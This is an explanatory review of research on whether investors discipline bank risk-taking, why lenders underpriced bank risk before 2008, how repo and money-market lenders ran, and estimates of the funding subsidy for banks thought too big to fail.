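Past returns helped to predict 12 of the 18 actions, many more than chance would explain, but they usually added little to predictions based on the accounts and the bank's earlier behavior. In the second step, share prices reacted significantly to only three or four of the unexpected actions, depending on the version of the test, and bond prices to only one. No action showed clear signs of beneficial influence, and the few significant combinations mostly looked perverse.

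Bliss and Flannery then used a looser test, checking only whether the signs of the estimates were consistent and ignoring their size. Each group of investors had 36 possible results. For shareholders, eight were consistently beneficial and four consistently perverse. For bondholders, eight were consistently beneficial and seven consistently perverse. If the signs were independent coin tosses, chance would produce only one or two of each kind. The perverse results also exceeded that number, which suggests that the signs were not independent and that the beneficial results are weak evidence of investor influence.

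The definition of "beneficial" also matters, because it refers to what investors want rather than to the bank's safety. A company was less likely to raise its dividend after its share and bond prices had both fallen. Shareholders liked unexpected dividend increases, so the test counts this response as perverse. A supervisor would welcome it, since a bank that pays out less keeps more capital. Even so, the response may not show investor influence, because a bank that expects lower profits has its own reasons to hold back its dividend.

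Shareholders and bondholders also often sent managers conflicting signals. Relative to their benchmarks, a company's shares and bonds moved in opposite directions in about 45% of quarters. Bliss and Flannery concluded that supervisors would be unwise to rely on investors to limit risk-taking. In an earlier version of their paper, they called market influence "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence".

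### Discipline that works in advance

Evanoff and Wall (2000), in *Subordinated Debt and Bank Capital Reform*, called Bliss and Flannery's result an outlier. Their main objection, quoted in Nier and Baumann's *Market Discipline, Disclosure and Moral Hazard in Banking* (2003), is that Bliss and Flannery looked for changes in behavior after a spread had moved, while advocates of subordinated debt mostly hope that banks will manage risk carefully to keep the spread from rising. Bliss and Flannery accept that their method probably finds only a lower bound on beneficial influence.

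The objection is fair, but it only explains why the test might fail to detect discipline. Evanoff and Wall cite studies of how banks fund themselves as evidence that banks do respond to investors. Matthew Billett, Jon Garfinkel and Edward O'Neal (1998) examined 109 downgrades by the credit rating agency Moody's between 1990 and 1995. In the quarter of the downgrade, the banks' uninsured deposits fell by 6.6% and their commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing, fell by 28%, while their insured deposits rose. Evanoff and Wall also cite the finding that riskier companies were less likely to issue subordinated debt.

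The downgraded banks responded to the loss of uninsured funding mainly by switching to insured deposits, as banks did again after the runs of 2023. At the conference where Bliss and Flannery presented their paper, Charles Calomiris pointed out that deposit insurance makes this switch possible. Before deposit insurance existed, a bank whose equity fell had to respond or lose its deposits.

Nier and Baumann tried to measure whether banks limit their risk in anticipation of how investors would react. They reasoned that a bank should face more pressure from investors if it relies heavily on uninsured funding, publishes more about its risks, and has little prospect of a government rescue. If banks respond to this pressure, such a bank should hold more capital than other banks with equally risky assets. They compared 729 listed banks in 32 countries from 1993 to 2000, using deposits from other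 banks as their measure of uninsured funding. Their results suggest that market discipline helps reduce the risk of insolvency.

This design can detect the effect of a threat that never has to be carried out, but it is hard to establish causation with it. For example, high capital may help a bank attract deposits from other banks, rather than result from them. Some measures of discipline hardly changed over the eight years, so much of the evidence comes from comparing banks and countries, which also differ in their laws, economies and supervisors.

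### How banks responded to their share prices

*Do Stock Markets Discipline US Bank Holding Companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence that share prices influence managers. It covers 899 companies between 1991 and 2007 and considers only extreme signals. A company received a "risk signal" if its shares were far more prone to sharp falls than those of the safest companies with a similar business. It received a "valuation signal" if its market value was far below what its business would predict. In each case, the gap had to be in the worst tenth of results from the preceding four years. Using only extreme signals partly addresses Rajan's concern, because a price is less likely to be extreme if investors expect managers to fix the problem.

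The study then estimated how companies changed over the next two years, using an equation of this form:

change in capital ratio = speed × (target ratio − current ratio)

If a company with a 10% ratio has a 12% target and closes half the gap in two years, its ratio rises by one percentage point. The researchers estimated whether the signals changed the target, the speed of adjustment or both, for this ratio and for other features of the business.

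After a risk signal, companies targeted more capital and more liquid assets, both of which make a bank safer. Their target capital ratio was about 6% higher than that of companies that received no signal (12.2% compared with 11.5%). Their target for liquid assets rose from 2.6% to 4.8% of total assets.

Companies responded differently to a valuation signal. They raised their target annual return on equity from 13.6% to 16.4%, cut their target costs from 61.4% to 55% of income, and lowered their target capital ratio to 10.4%. Shareholders unhappy with their share price seem to have got a more profitable bank with less capital to absorb losses. Holding less capital would itself raise the return on equity.

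The main alternative explanation for these results is pressure from supervisors. For their sample period, Baele and colleagues found only 38 formal actions under the 1991 early-intervention rules in the FDIC's records and six in the Federal Reserve's, too few to explain the pattern. But supervisors also press banks informally and in confidence, and more capital and more liquid assets are what they would ask for. Supervisory pressure is a less natural explanation for the cost-cutting, but cutting costs does not in itself reduce risk.

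Shared news is less of a problem for the valuation result. If a low share price only reflected bad prospects, profits should fall afterwards, yet these companies aimed for higher profits. Shared news is harder to rule out for the risk signal, because companies' target for bad loans also rose after that signal. The paper suggests that managers may have begun to report bad loans more honestly, but investors may also have expected the losses.

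Investors might instead influence a bank by getting its managers replaced, which Rajan thought would be easier to detect than small adjustments. Klaus Schaeck and three co-authors (2012) studied small and medium-sized US banks from 1990 to 2007. Weak banks were more likely to remove their managers, especially if they had large debtholders. They found no conclusive evidence that shareholders or depositors had the same effect. Banks that removed their managers did not consistently perform better, even three years later.

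### Does subordinated debt make banks safer?

Bondholders can restrain a bank through the bond's price and through covenants, which are clauses that limit what the borrower may do, such as making certain investments or borrowing more. Vidhan Goyal (2005) found that US banks with more to gain from risk-taking were more likely to issue subordinated debt with restrictive covenants. Bondholders therefore seem to have recognized which banks were dangerous and asked for protection. But Goyal studied the contracts rather than the banks' later behavior, so he did not estimate how much risk the covenants prevented, and some may have forbidden things the banks never intended to do.

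Regulators then made such covenants harder to use. After the Basel Accord of 1988, subordinated debt with restrictive covenants often could not count towards a bank's required capital, and to count, the debt also needed an original maturity of at least five years. These rules stop bondholders from taking their money out of a troubled bank, which helps protect depositors. As Evanoff and Wall point out, the long maturity also means that a bank seldom has to go back to investors in the debt market.

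Subordinated debt may make a bank riskier unless bondholders exert enough pressure to outweigh its effect on shareholders' incentives. A bank that uses it in place of equity has higher leverage, so its shareholders have more reason to gamble.

Ashcraft (2006), in *Does the Market Discipline Banks?*, tested whether bondholders influence banks separately from supervisors. Supervisors at the time largely counted equity and subordinated debt together as capital, while bondholders cared about the equity that would absorb losses before their bonds did. Two banks with the same total capital should therefore face similar pressure from supervisors, but the one with more subordinated debt should face more pressure from bondholders. Ashcraft counted a bank as distressed if its problem loans exceeded about 40% of its capital, and about 61% of distressed banks were still distressed a year later.

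The table shows how this probability changed when subordinated debt made up 10 percentage points more of a distressed bank's capital.

| Banks and period | Change in probability of remaining distressed |
|---|---|
| All banks, 1984–90 | +2.4 points |
| All banks, 1991–2004 | −3.5 points |
| Banks without a holding company, 1991–2004 | −7.6 points |

The change after 1991 fits the view that bondholders started to put pressure on banks once they expected to bear losses. But ten points is a large difference. Only 5% of the observations were of banks with any subordinated debt, and that debt averaged 12% of their capital.

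Banks also choose how much of this debt to issue, which could bias the results in either direction. When a bank writes off bad loans, its equity shrinks and debt makes up more of its capital, so the debt may look harmful. It may look helpful if investors lend mainly to banks they expect to recover. Ashcraft tried to avoid both biases by using state taxes on company profits. Interest is tax-deductible, so banks in high-tax states have a reason to borrow more that is unrelated to their condition. With this method, 10 points more debt reduced the chance of remaining distressed by 7.8 points over the whole period. But tax rates barely changed within most states, so the estimate depends on comparing states whose economies may have differed in other ways.

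The published version, *Does the market discipline banks?* (Ashcraft, 2008), concludes more narrowly that subordinated debt reduced failure and distress only where investors could impose real constraints. They could do so at banks owned by holding companies, where the investor also controlled the bank as a shareholder, and at stand-alone banks before the Basel Accord, when bonds had restrictive covenants. For stand-alone banks after the accord, and for debt issued by holding companies, replacing equity with subordinated debt made failure and distress more likely.

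For stand-alone banks, this nearly reverses the 2006 result that the debt was harmful before 1991 and helpful afterwards. The published explanation fits well with Goyal's work on covenants, but a result that changes this much between versions is weak support for requiring banks to issue the debt. The benefit at banks owned by holding companies is also little evidence of how outside bondholders affect risk, because a parent company can already tell its bank what to do.

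*The Disciplinary Effect of Subordinated Debt on Bank Risk Taking* (Nguyen, 2011) finds more support for market discipline. It finds that among listed banks worldwide from 2002 to 2008, those with more subordinated debt later took less risk, including during the financial crisis. Other kinds of uninsured debt did not seem to have this effect. Nguyen also matched banks that first reported subordinated debt between 2003 and 2007 with similar banks, and again found that the debt was associated with lower risk.

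Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. Cautious managers, for example, may find subordinated debt cheaper to issue, but their banks would have taken less risk even without it. The effect also appeared only in countries above a certain level of bank regulation and economic development. Bondholders may need good regulation to be effective, or the estimate may partly reflect what regulators did.

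### Should a market price trigger intervention?

Even if managers ignore market prices, supervisors may act on them. By 2000, US supervisors were ranking large banks by their debt spreads, but it is hard to tell how much this changed banks' behavior. Baele and colleagues note that separating investors' influence from supervisors' would probably require an experiment or full information on supervisors' actions, including informal ones.

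Evanoff and Wall wanted market prices to have a more formal role in supervision. The 1991 law requires supervisors to step in as a bank's capital falls, but it measures capital by accounting values, which can stay high after the market value of the assets has dropped. Banks also know their risks better than supervisors do, and can shift towards assets for which the rules require too little capital. The price of a bank's debt reflects investors' view of the whole bank, so it is harder to manipulate in this way.

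Congress adopted only a weak version of the idea. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required the largest national banks to have highly rated debt outstanding before expanding into certain new financial activities. The requirement therefore relied on rating agencies' judgments rather than market prices. Nguyen reports that regulators had practical doubts about price signals because banks issued subordinated debt infrequently and on differing terms, and investors seldom traded it. Calomiris thought that Congress and many regulators also preferred to keep their discretion.

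A deeper problem with a price trigger is that investors will price in the expected intervention. Suppose supervisors promise to intervene whenever a bond trades below 90, and intervention adds 8 to the bond's value.

| Bond's value without intervention | Price if investors expect intervention | Price if they expect none | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 100 | 92 | No intervention |
| 86 | 94 | 86 | No consistent price |
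| 78 | 86 | 78 | Intervention |

The rule works for the healthiest and the weakest of these banks. In the middle case, investors will pay 94 if they expect help, but at that price supervisors do nothing and the bond is worth only 86. If investors expect no help, they will pay 86, and supervisors then step in. Either expectation turns out to be wrong, so the trigger fails for banks in moderate trouble, where early action would be most useful.

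A different problem arises if intervention hurts bondholders, for example by converting their bonds into shares worth less. Suppose intervention reduces a bond's value from 94 to 86, and the trigger price lies between the two. The bond could then trade at 94 if investors expect no intervention or at 86 if they expect it, and either expectation would prove correct. A rumor could push the price below the trigger and cause the loss that investors feared.

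Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott (2010) analyzed this circularity and concluded that market prices work best when the supervisor also has its own information. An examiner who has estimated from the loan files that the bond is worth about 86 can recognize a price of 94 as a sign that investors expect help, which an automatic rule cannot do.

### How strong is the evidence for influence?

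The evidence that investors influence banks' risk-taking is much weaker than the evidence that they monitor it. Many researchers studying bonds, deposits and shares in several countries have found that investors distinguish between safer and riskier banks when they expect to bear losses. Only a few have tested whether banks take less risk in response. Bliss and Flannery found no reliable effect, and Ashcraft's results changed substantially between versions of the paper. Findings more favorable to investor influence could instead be explained by pressure from supervisors or pre-existing differences between the banks.

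Bank managers probably pay some attention to their share price, since Baele and colleagues found sizable changes in costs and profits after a low valuation. But a low valuation also led banks to aim for less capital, so responding to investors does not necessarily mean taking less risk. When lenders worry, banks' clearest response is to replace them with insured depositors.

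## Why did creditors let banks borrow so much before 2008?

Until mid-2007, the largest American banks borrowed heavily and lenders charged them almost nothing for the risk, so the banks' managers had no warning from investors to respond to.

### How much banks owed and what lenders charged

Between 2000 and 2007, large US bank holding companies generally had assets of 16 to 22 times their equity. Investment banks, which dealt in securities and relied little on insured deposits, borrowed even more relative to their equity. *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* (Min, 2015) cites figures from the official US inquiry into the crisis, which put the ratio at 32 for Goldman Sachs and 40 for Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers. At a ratio of 40, a 2.5% fall in the value of the assets leaves nothing for shareholders.

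The investment banks had been this highly leveraged for years. In *Prone to Fail*, Duffie (2018) finds that the average leverage of the five largest was about as high a decade before the crisis as at its start. But together with the four largest commercial banks, they tripled their total assets over that decade, mostly with borrowed money. Their leverage was also much higher at times than the published figures, because supervisors checked it only at the end of each quarter.

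Before 2008, lenders charged large banks very little for the risk that they might fail. *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020) puts the average spread on one-year loans to giant banks at around 10 basis points. This spread is the gap between LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to one another without collateral, and the overnight index swap rate, which is close to risk-free. A bank borrowing $1 billion for a year therefore paid about $1 million in extra interest for this risk. Some banks were later found to have manipulated LIBOR, but it moved closely with other measures of banks' borrowing costs.

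The market for longer-term debt was just as calm. Min charts CDS prices and senior and subordinated bond yields for Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which both later lost heavily on mortgages. None of these measures reacted to the firms' growing risk until after July 2007. Britain's Financial Services Authority concluded that CDS prices for 16 large American and European firms had implied historically low risk. Kevin Lee and two co-authors found no link between subordinated debt yields and the usual measures of bank risk from 2002 to 2007, although most studies of the 1990s had found one.

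Investors had public reasons to worry from 2006, when US house prices began to fall. Ownit, a large lender to subprime borrowers (people with weak credit records), collapsed that December, and New Century, one of the biggest, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. Prices of the lower-rated securities backed by subprime mortgages started to fall early in 2007, but the top-rated ones traded close to full value until the summer. In July, rating agencies downgraded more than 1,000 subprime securities. The interbank spread jumped in August, and after that lenders charged the banks they thought riskier considerably more than the rest.

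### Did lenders count on a rescue?

Before 2008, US authorities had no safe way to close a giant financial firm. Bankruptcy courts normally freeze a failed company's contracts, but the law exempted derivatives and repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities. The firm's trading partners could cancel their contracts at once and sell the collateral, pushing down prices for everyone else. Duffie argues that lenders foresaw this damage, expected the government to prevent it, and so charged little for the risk.

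On this account, cheap debt was enough reason for bankers to borrow heavily, even if they were not counting on a rescue. Their trading desks could borrow to earn a few basis points on trades that would have lost money at a higher funding cost.

The best evidence comes from comparing two market prices. Put options on a bank's shares pay out if the share price collapses, so their prices reflect the chance of default whether or not the state protects creditors. The price of a credit default swap also depends on how much creditors would lose. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, combines the two to estimate the loss that creditors expected if a large US bank defaulted. Before the crisis, that loss was about 10% of what they were owed. If they expected to lose 60% without a rescue and nothing with one, they must have thought a rescue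 about 83% likely. They may instead have expected to recover most of their money from the bank's own assets, and the two prices alone cannot rule that out.

Min rejects the explanation that creditors expected a rescue, because the timing doesn't fit. Nobody had promised a rescue, so creditors should have charged at least somewhat more as risks grew. In July 2007 they suddenly became very sensitive to risk, even though the prospect of a rescue had not disappeared.

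The lack of a reaction in spreads before 2007 is weaker evidence than it seems. If creditors expected to lose 10% of what they were owed in a default, and the risk of default doubled from 0.5% to 1% a year, the spread would have risen only from 5 basis points to 10, which would be hard to see on a chart.

The sudden reaction is harder to explain by expectations of a government rescue alone. Falasconi finds that creditors' expected loss in a default rose to roughly 40% in 2007–09, which by itself would raise a spread from 10 basis points to 40. The three-month interbank spread, which had also been about 10 basis points, passed 350 in October 2008. A scramble for cash caused part of that increase, but lenders must also have sharply raised their estimates of the probability of default. Before the crisis, they had thought default very unlikely, whatever they expected the government to do after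 one.

### Collateral, short loans and early exit

Much of the banks' money came from lenders who could take it back the next morning. Each of the five big investment banks borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars overnight in the repo market. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) gives the example of a bank that sells a $100 bond for $80 and agrees to buy it back for $88, with the extra $8 as interest. The $20 difference between the bond's value and the loan is called the haircut. If the bank fails, the lender can sell the bond and get the $80 back unless the price has fallen by more than a fifth. The lender therefore has more reason to study the bond than to study the bank, and may not study either if the loan is only for one night.

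Min adds that many of these lenders wanted a substitute for cash, not an investment, and cash is most useful when nobody has to check what it is worth. In the 19th century, when American banks issued their own notes, merchants had to discount a note according to how far away the bank was and how long it had been sound, which made trade cumbersome. Large institutions used repos and commercial paper (short-term debt that companies and banks sell to investors) as a kind of deposit. Money market funds bought much of this debt, and their managers typically relied on credit ratings instead of doing their own analysis. Min contrasts these buyers with capital market investors, such as shareholders, who do study risk.

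Lenders also had a reason to make their loans ever shorter. In *The Maturity Rat Race*, Brunnermeier and Oehmke show how a bank and one of its lenders can both gain from shortening that lender's loan, at the expense of the bank's other lenders.

Suppose a bank borrows 100 from each of many lenders and has an 80% chance of surviving to repay them. If it fails, it can repay each lender only 50. Lenders who wait until the end must be promised 112.5 to break even. Halfway through, news arrives that changes the chance of survival to either 60% or 100%, with each equally likely. One lender has made a short loan and can set new terms after the news.

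| | After bad news | After good news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed to each long-term lender | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Owed to the short-term lender | 128.6 | 100 | 114.3 |
| Owners' expected cost of a long-term loan | 67.5 | 112.5 | 90 |
| Owners' expected cost of the short-term loan | 77.1 | 100 | 88.6 |

Shortening the loan raises the average amount the bank owes that lender but lowers what the bank's owners expect to pay, because they pay only if the bank survives, and the debt is largest when the bank is most likely to fail. The owners gain 1.4. The other lenders lose the same amount, because after bad news the short-term lender has a larger claim on whatever is left if the bank fails.

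The remaining long-term lenders expect this, so they ask for short loans too. If loans can be renewed on many dates, the process can repeat until all the debt has the shortest possible maturity. The incentive is stronger when news changes the bank's chance of survival more. If news in the example moved that chance only to 70% or 90%, the owners would gain about 0.35 instead of 1.4. Ordinary companies can promise lenders not to shorten their debts, but a bank that borrows every day from many lenders would find such a promise costly and hard to prove. Consistent with this theory, securities dealers came to rely much more on overnight repos between 2001 and 2008, both in total and relative to longer ones.

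The theory explains why banks borrowed short-term better than it explains why they could borrow cheaply. In Brunnermeier and Oehmke's model, lenders foresee the danger of a run and charge enough interest to break even, so the race towards short-term loans should have made borrowing more expensive.

The collateral explanation has a similar weakness. Gorton and Metrick's index of average haircuts, which excludes US Treasury securities, was zero in early 2007. Lenders who doubted the banks and relied on collateral should have wanted a cushion against a fall in its value, so they must have trusted the bonds too. According to Duffie, money market funds also might have had to sell their collateral very quickly at low prices after a default, because regulations barred them from investing in the kinds of securities they had accepted.

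Lenders could assume that supervisors were watching the banks. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had expected markets to price risks and make banks control them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the five big investment banks, had 21 people doing that work in September 2008.

### Off-balance-sheet vehicles and AAA ratings

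Perhaps lenders would have charged more if they had known how much risk the banks were taking. Banks kept some of that risk in legally separate companies called conduits, which bought loans and mortgage securities and paid for them by selling commercial paper to money market funds and other investors. Because these assets were not on the banks' balance sheets, the banks needed much less capital against them.

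Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez (2013) found that commercial banks used conduits to securitize assets worth $1.3 trillion, while guaranteeing the investors who bought the conduits' commercial paper. The banks, especially those with less capital, designed the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, but they kept most of the risk. When investors stopped buying the commercial paper in 2007, the losses fell mainly on the banks. Banks also took back structured investment vehicles, which were similar to conduits, often to protect their reputations. A creditor who looked only at a bank's published leverage would have missed these commitments.

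Credit ratings could hide risk too. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal mortgages, and each default costs half the loan. A senior security has first claim on 80% of the pool's value, so it loses money only if more than 40 borrowers default. If each borrower has an independent 10% chance of default, that will practically never happen, so the highest rating, AAA, seems justified.

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a national housing slump in which half the borrowers default, and that otherwise only about 6% do. The average default rate is still 10%, but the senior security now has a one-in-ten chance of a loss. An investor could read every loan file without learning which of these descriptions was right.

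Flannery (2008), in *The Subprime Crisis*, considers three ways the rating agencies might have gone wrong: making an honest mistake in their models, trying to win market share, or being slow to update their models as new data arrived. Only the last two would be failures of market influence. Issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies may have cared more about their growing business than about their long-term reputations.

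Hidden risk poorly explains why lenders were so calm in early 2007, because so much of the bad news was already public. The main investors in mortgage securities were large institutions with access to detailed data on the loans. The banks' own guarantees left them with the losses, which is evidence against the idea that insiders were knowingly passing bad assets to outsiders. Hidden risk better explains what happened next, when lenders knew that someone had large losses but could not tell who, and so had reason to avoid many banks at once.

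### Did investors misjudge the chance of a crash?

Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (2012) offer a theory in which investors consider only the most likely outcomes. Investors want safe assets, so banks create securities that are safe in every outcome they consider. Since nobody is worried, banks sell a great many. When bad news makes an overlooked outcome seem possible, investors discover that they own far more risk than they wanted and try to sell at the same time.

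Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong (2017) tested whether bank shareholders overlook the risk of a crash during credit booms, using data from 20 developed countries between 1920 and 2012. Rapid growth in bank lending made a later crash in bank shares more likely. Shareholders who understood this should have demanded higher average returns, but returns were lower. After the largest booms, the predicted return on bank shares over the next three years was 37.3% below the return on safe assets. Investors who merely liked risk would not have held shares on those terms, because they could expect to earn more from safe assets.

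That is strong evidence of a mistake, but not necessarily an obvious one. Severe crises are rare and tend to hit many countries together, so even 90 years of data contain few independent examples. Investors before 2008 also did not have this study's results.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) compared the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers in mortgage securitization with those of lawyers and of analysts who covered other industries. If the managers had known in 2004–06 that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold their homes or at least put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to housing particularly aggressively. They apparently believed in the market they were helping to build. The study is weaker evidence of what the money market funds and foreign banks that lent to their employers believed.

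Economists tend to accept that misjudgment was important. Duffie reports a 2017 University of Chicago poll in which European and American economists rated 12 possible causes of the crisis. "Underestimated risks" came second, after flawed regulation and supervision, while the belief that firms were too big to fail came eighth. But the poll covered the whole crisis rather than the price of bank debt.

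The main difficulty for this explanation is that some people did see the danger. The economist Robert Shiller warned repeatedly that house prices were unsustainable, and the hedge fund manager John Paulson began betting against mortgage securities in early 2006. Citigroup's chief underwriter warned senior executives about billions of dollars in possible losses. The bank then moved him to another job, where he supervised two people instead of 220. Although these cases show that the risk was foreseeable, most lenders may still have missed it. In slides from September 2008, Flannery asked who had done better than the market, which was a fair question because many supervisors had also missed the risk.

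Investors may have encouraged banks to take more risk before 2008. Toronto-Dominion Bank's chief executive recalled that when the bank decided in 2006 to leave the market for complex structured products, share analysts wrote that he was an idiot. The Financial Services Authority concluded that rising share prices had strengthened bank managers' belief in their aggressive growth strategies.

### Damage to people outside the contract

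Even lenders who judged risk perfectly would have charged banks too little to protect the public. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would cost lenders 10 and other people 50. Lenders need to charge 0.1 a year to cover their expected loss, but the total expected loss is 0.6. A bank that pays only for its lenders' expected loss will take some risks that cost society more than they earn.

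The crisis clearly did great damage beyond the banks and their creditors. People who had never lent to a bank lost jobs and homes, and businesses lost their credit lines. Duffie judges that the housing slump hurt the rest of the economy much more than it had to because the largest financial firms were weak.

However, damage to outsiders cannot directly explain why spreads hardly moved, because lenders who ignored everyone else's losses still had reason to charge more as their own expected losses grew. Outside damage can still affect spreads indirectly, because it made a rescue likely. A government can more easily let a bank fail if the failure hurts only those who chose to lend to it.

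### Which observations separate the explanations?

Investors underpriced risk well beyond the firms that seemed too big to fail. Mortgage securities are a good test of the rescue explanation because they were claims on pools of loans, not on a large bank that the government would need to save. Investors still valued the AAA-rated ones at close to full value until June 2007. By June 2008, an index of those issued in the second half of 2005 had fallen to 92% of full value, and an index of those issued in the following six months had fallen to 69%. Spreads on American junk bonds also reached their lowest level in at least a decade in mid-2007, although hardly anyone expected the state to rescue the companies that issued them.

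The investment banks are a less clear test of the rescue explanation. They had no deposit insurance and, before March 2008, could not borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency as commercial banks could. They still borrowed cheaply, which would count against the explanation if their lenders expected no rescue. But the surprise when Lehman failed suggests that many lenders did expect one.

Subordinated bondholders at Citigroup and Merrill Lynch held long-term debt with no collateral and no early exit, yet yields on their bonds did not react before July 2007 either. This weakens the explanation that collateral and early exit made lenders comfortable. It also weakens Min's distinction between buyers of cash-like debt and capital market investors, since these bondholders were capital market investors, who were supposed to study risk.

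Better disclosure would probably not have been enough to make investors more careful before 2008. The best evidence comes from bond insurers, which promised to cover losses on other firms' bonds. By September 2007 they had guaranteed more than $1 trillion of asset-backed securities and about $300 billion of securities built from other debts. They had access to detailed information about the assets, long experience in assessing credit risk and their own money at stake, yet several suffered ruinous losses.

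Shareholders' behavior helps show whether creditors misjudged the risk or were counting on a rescue or an early exit. Shareholders could not count on a bailout to protect them, and they had no collateral. Existing shareholders might have stayed because they liked the gamble, but new ones had no reason to overpay for shares. According to Flannery, financial firms worldwide had reported losses of $381 billion by May 2008 and had raised $266 billion in new capital. Most of the investors who supplied that capital probably thought the worst was over.

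Given these observations, the most convincing explanation for why so many kinds of investors were calm at once is that they misjudged the risk. Expectations of a rescue probably lowered banks' borrowing costs further, since creditors seem to have expected much smaller losses in a default than they would have suffered without one. Both explanations can be true, but each makes the other hard to measure. Creditors who think a default is nearly impossible, for example, have little reason to estimate how likely a rescue would be.

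### How lenders left

Lenders to the conduits were among the first to stop lending. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that had invested in subprime securities, and investors began refusing to buy new commercial paper when their old paper matured. The banks had to honor their guarantees, which brought assets back onto their balance sheets just as other lenders were becoming nervous.

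Repo lenders could demand larger haircuts to reduce their exposure without refusing to lend. A haircut also limits a bank's leverage, because the bank has to pay for the part of the bond that the repo does not cover. The table shows the limit for a bank that finances all its bonds with repos and its own equity.

| Haircut | Equity needed to hold $100 of bonds | Highest possible leverage |
|---|---|---|
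| 0% | $0 | No limit |
| 5% | $5 | 20 |
| 20% | $20 | 5 |
| 50% | $50 | 2 |

Gorton and Metrick report that their index of haircuts rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008, and that lenders stopped accepting some kinds of collateral. In their illustration, banks borrow $10 trillion through repos with no haircut. If the average haircut rises to 20%, they must find $2 trillion elsewhere. They can raise some of it by issuing new securities, but selling bonds pushes down prices and makes lenders demand even larger haircuts.

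The index gives equal weight to nine types of collateral, including some that lenders had come to distrust, so it may exaggerate how much repo funding banks lost overall. Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker (2014) studied the large part of the market in which money market funds lent to dealers through two clearing banks. They found that haircuts there barely changed, even for Lehman. Its lenders instead stopped lending shortly before it failed, which gives a borrower even less warning than raising haircuts does.

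Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 spread the run to the lenders' own investors. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that had bought Lehman's commercial paper, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of the usual dollar. Within days, investors withdrew more than $300 billion from similar funds, including funds with little or no exposure to Lehman. Money market funds were among the main lenders to securities dealers, who now risked losing the loans that financed their bonds.

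The Federal Reserve and the Treasury took over much of the lending that private investors had abandoned. They lent to securities dealers, supported the commercial paper market and guaranteed money market funds. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies to get access to the safety net for banks.

Lenders limited how much banks could borrow too late to keep them from taking the risks. A modest haircut in 2005 would have made it more expensive to buy mortgage securities. By late 2008 the banks already owned these securities, and larger haircuts forced the banks to sell when there were few buyers.

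## How large was the funding subsidy for banks thought too big to fail?

The funding subsidy is the interest a bank saves because lenders expect a rescue. If a bank has $1 trillion of uninsured debt and lenders charge it 30 basis points less for this reason, it saves $3 billion a year. Economists cannot observe what the same bank would have paid if nobody had expected a rescue, so they have tried to estimate the subsidy by comparing large banks with small ones, by converting credit ratings into interest rates, and by modelling the spread a bank would pay without support.

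### Comparing large banks with small ones

The simplest way to estimate the subsidy is to subtract large banks' spreads from those of other banks. The IMF (2014) did this for 2003–13 and found that the largest banks in advanced economies paid about 25 basis points less on average. In the United States, large banks paid more than smaller ones for most of that period, and Goldman Sachs and others have argued from such figures that the subsidy is negligible. But large US banks also had higher leverage and issued longer-term bonds. When the IMF compared them only with banks of similar leverage, the large banks paid less.

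A simple comparison of spreads can also miss the subsidy because the guarantee encourages a bank to take more risk. If a large bank has a 50% chance of rescue but twice the default risk of a small bank with no chance of rescue, the two pay the same spread and there seems to be no subsidy.

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, therefore controlled for risk. For 1990 to 2012, they used about 45,000 monthly observations of bonds from more than 300 US financial firms, and 75,000 from about 1,000 firms in other industries. A firm counted as large in a given year if it was in the top tenth of its group by assets. Large financial firms paid about 30 basis points less to borrow than other financial firms with similar leverage, profits and distance to default.

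Size might lower borrowing costs in any industry, so Acharya and colleagues also measured its effect outside finance. Large non-financial firms paid about 2 basis points less than smaller ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving from being large was 24 basis points greater for financial firms. By multiplying each year's estimate by the large firms' uninsured liabilities, the researchers estimated that the subsidy averaged $30 billion a year and exceeded $100 billion during the crisis.

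Two 2013 versions of *The End of Market Discipline?* gave similar long-run averages for the funding advantage but different dollar values at its peak. The earlier version put the advantage at an average of about 28 basis points over 1990–2010 and above 120 in 2009, worth about $20 billion in an average year and more than $100 billion at the peak. In the December version, Acharya and colleagues reported an average of 24 basis points over 1990–2011 and above 100 in 2009, and valued the 2009 subsidy at more than $170 billion.

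Stefan Jacewitz and Jonathan Pogach (2014) measured how much more a bank paid on deposit accounts with a minimum balance of $100,000, the insurance limit at the time, than on accounts with a minimum of $25,000. They compared accounts within each bank because large banks may pay less on deposits for other reasons, such as having more branches, which should affect small and large accounts alike. Siegert and Willison (2015), in *Estimating the extent of the ‘too big to fail’ problem*, a Bank of England review, report that from 2006 to 2008 this premium was 39 basis points lower at banks with more than $200 billion in assets. The difference disappeared when the insurance limit rose to $250,000 in 2008. This fits well with the explanation that depositors expected large banks to be rescued, although much else changed in banking that year.

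GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) shows how much the estimated subsidy can depend on the choice of statistical model. For each year from 2006 to 2013, GAO estimated 42 models that measured size, credit risk and ease of trading in different ways. It used them to compare the bond spreads of a bank with $1 trillion in assets and an otherwise similar bank with $10 billion. All 42 models showed the larger bank borrowing more cheaply in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed it paying more than the smaller bank for 2011 to 2013.

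### Converting credit ratings into interest rates

The rating uplift is the gap between a bank's overall credit rating, which allows for outside support, and its rating without that support. In *Structural Corporate Degradation Due to Too-Big-to-Fail Finance*, the law professor Mark Roe gives the example of Citibank after the crisis. Moody's rated it Baa3, close to junk, on its own strength and A3, three notches higher, with support. If Baa3 bonds typically paid a spread of 200 basis points and A3 bonds 140, the uplift would be worth 60 basis points.

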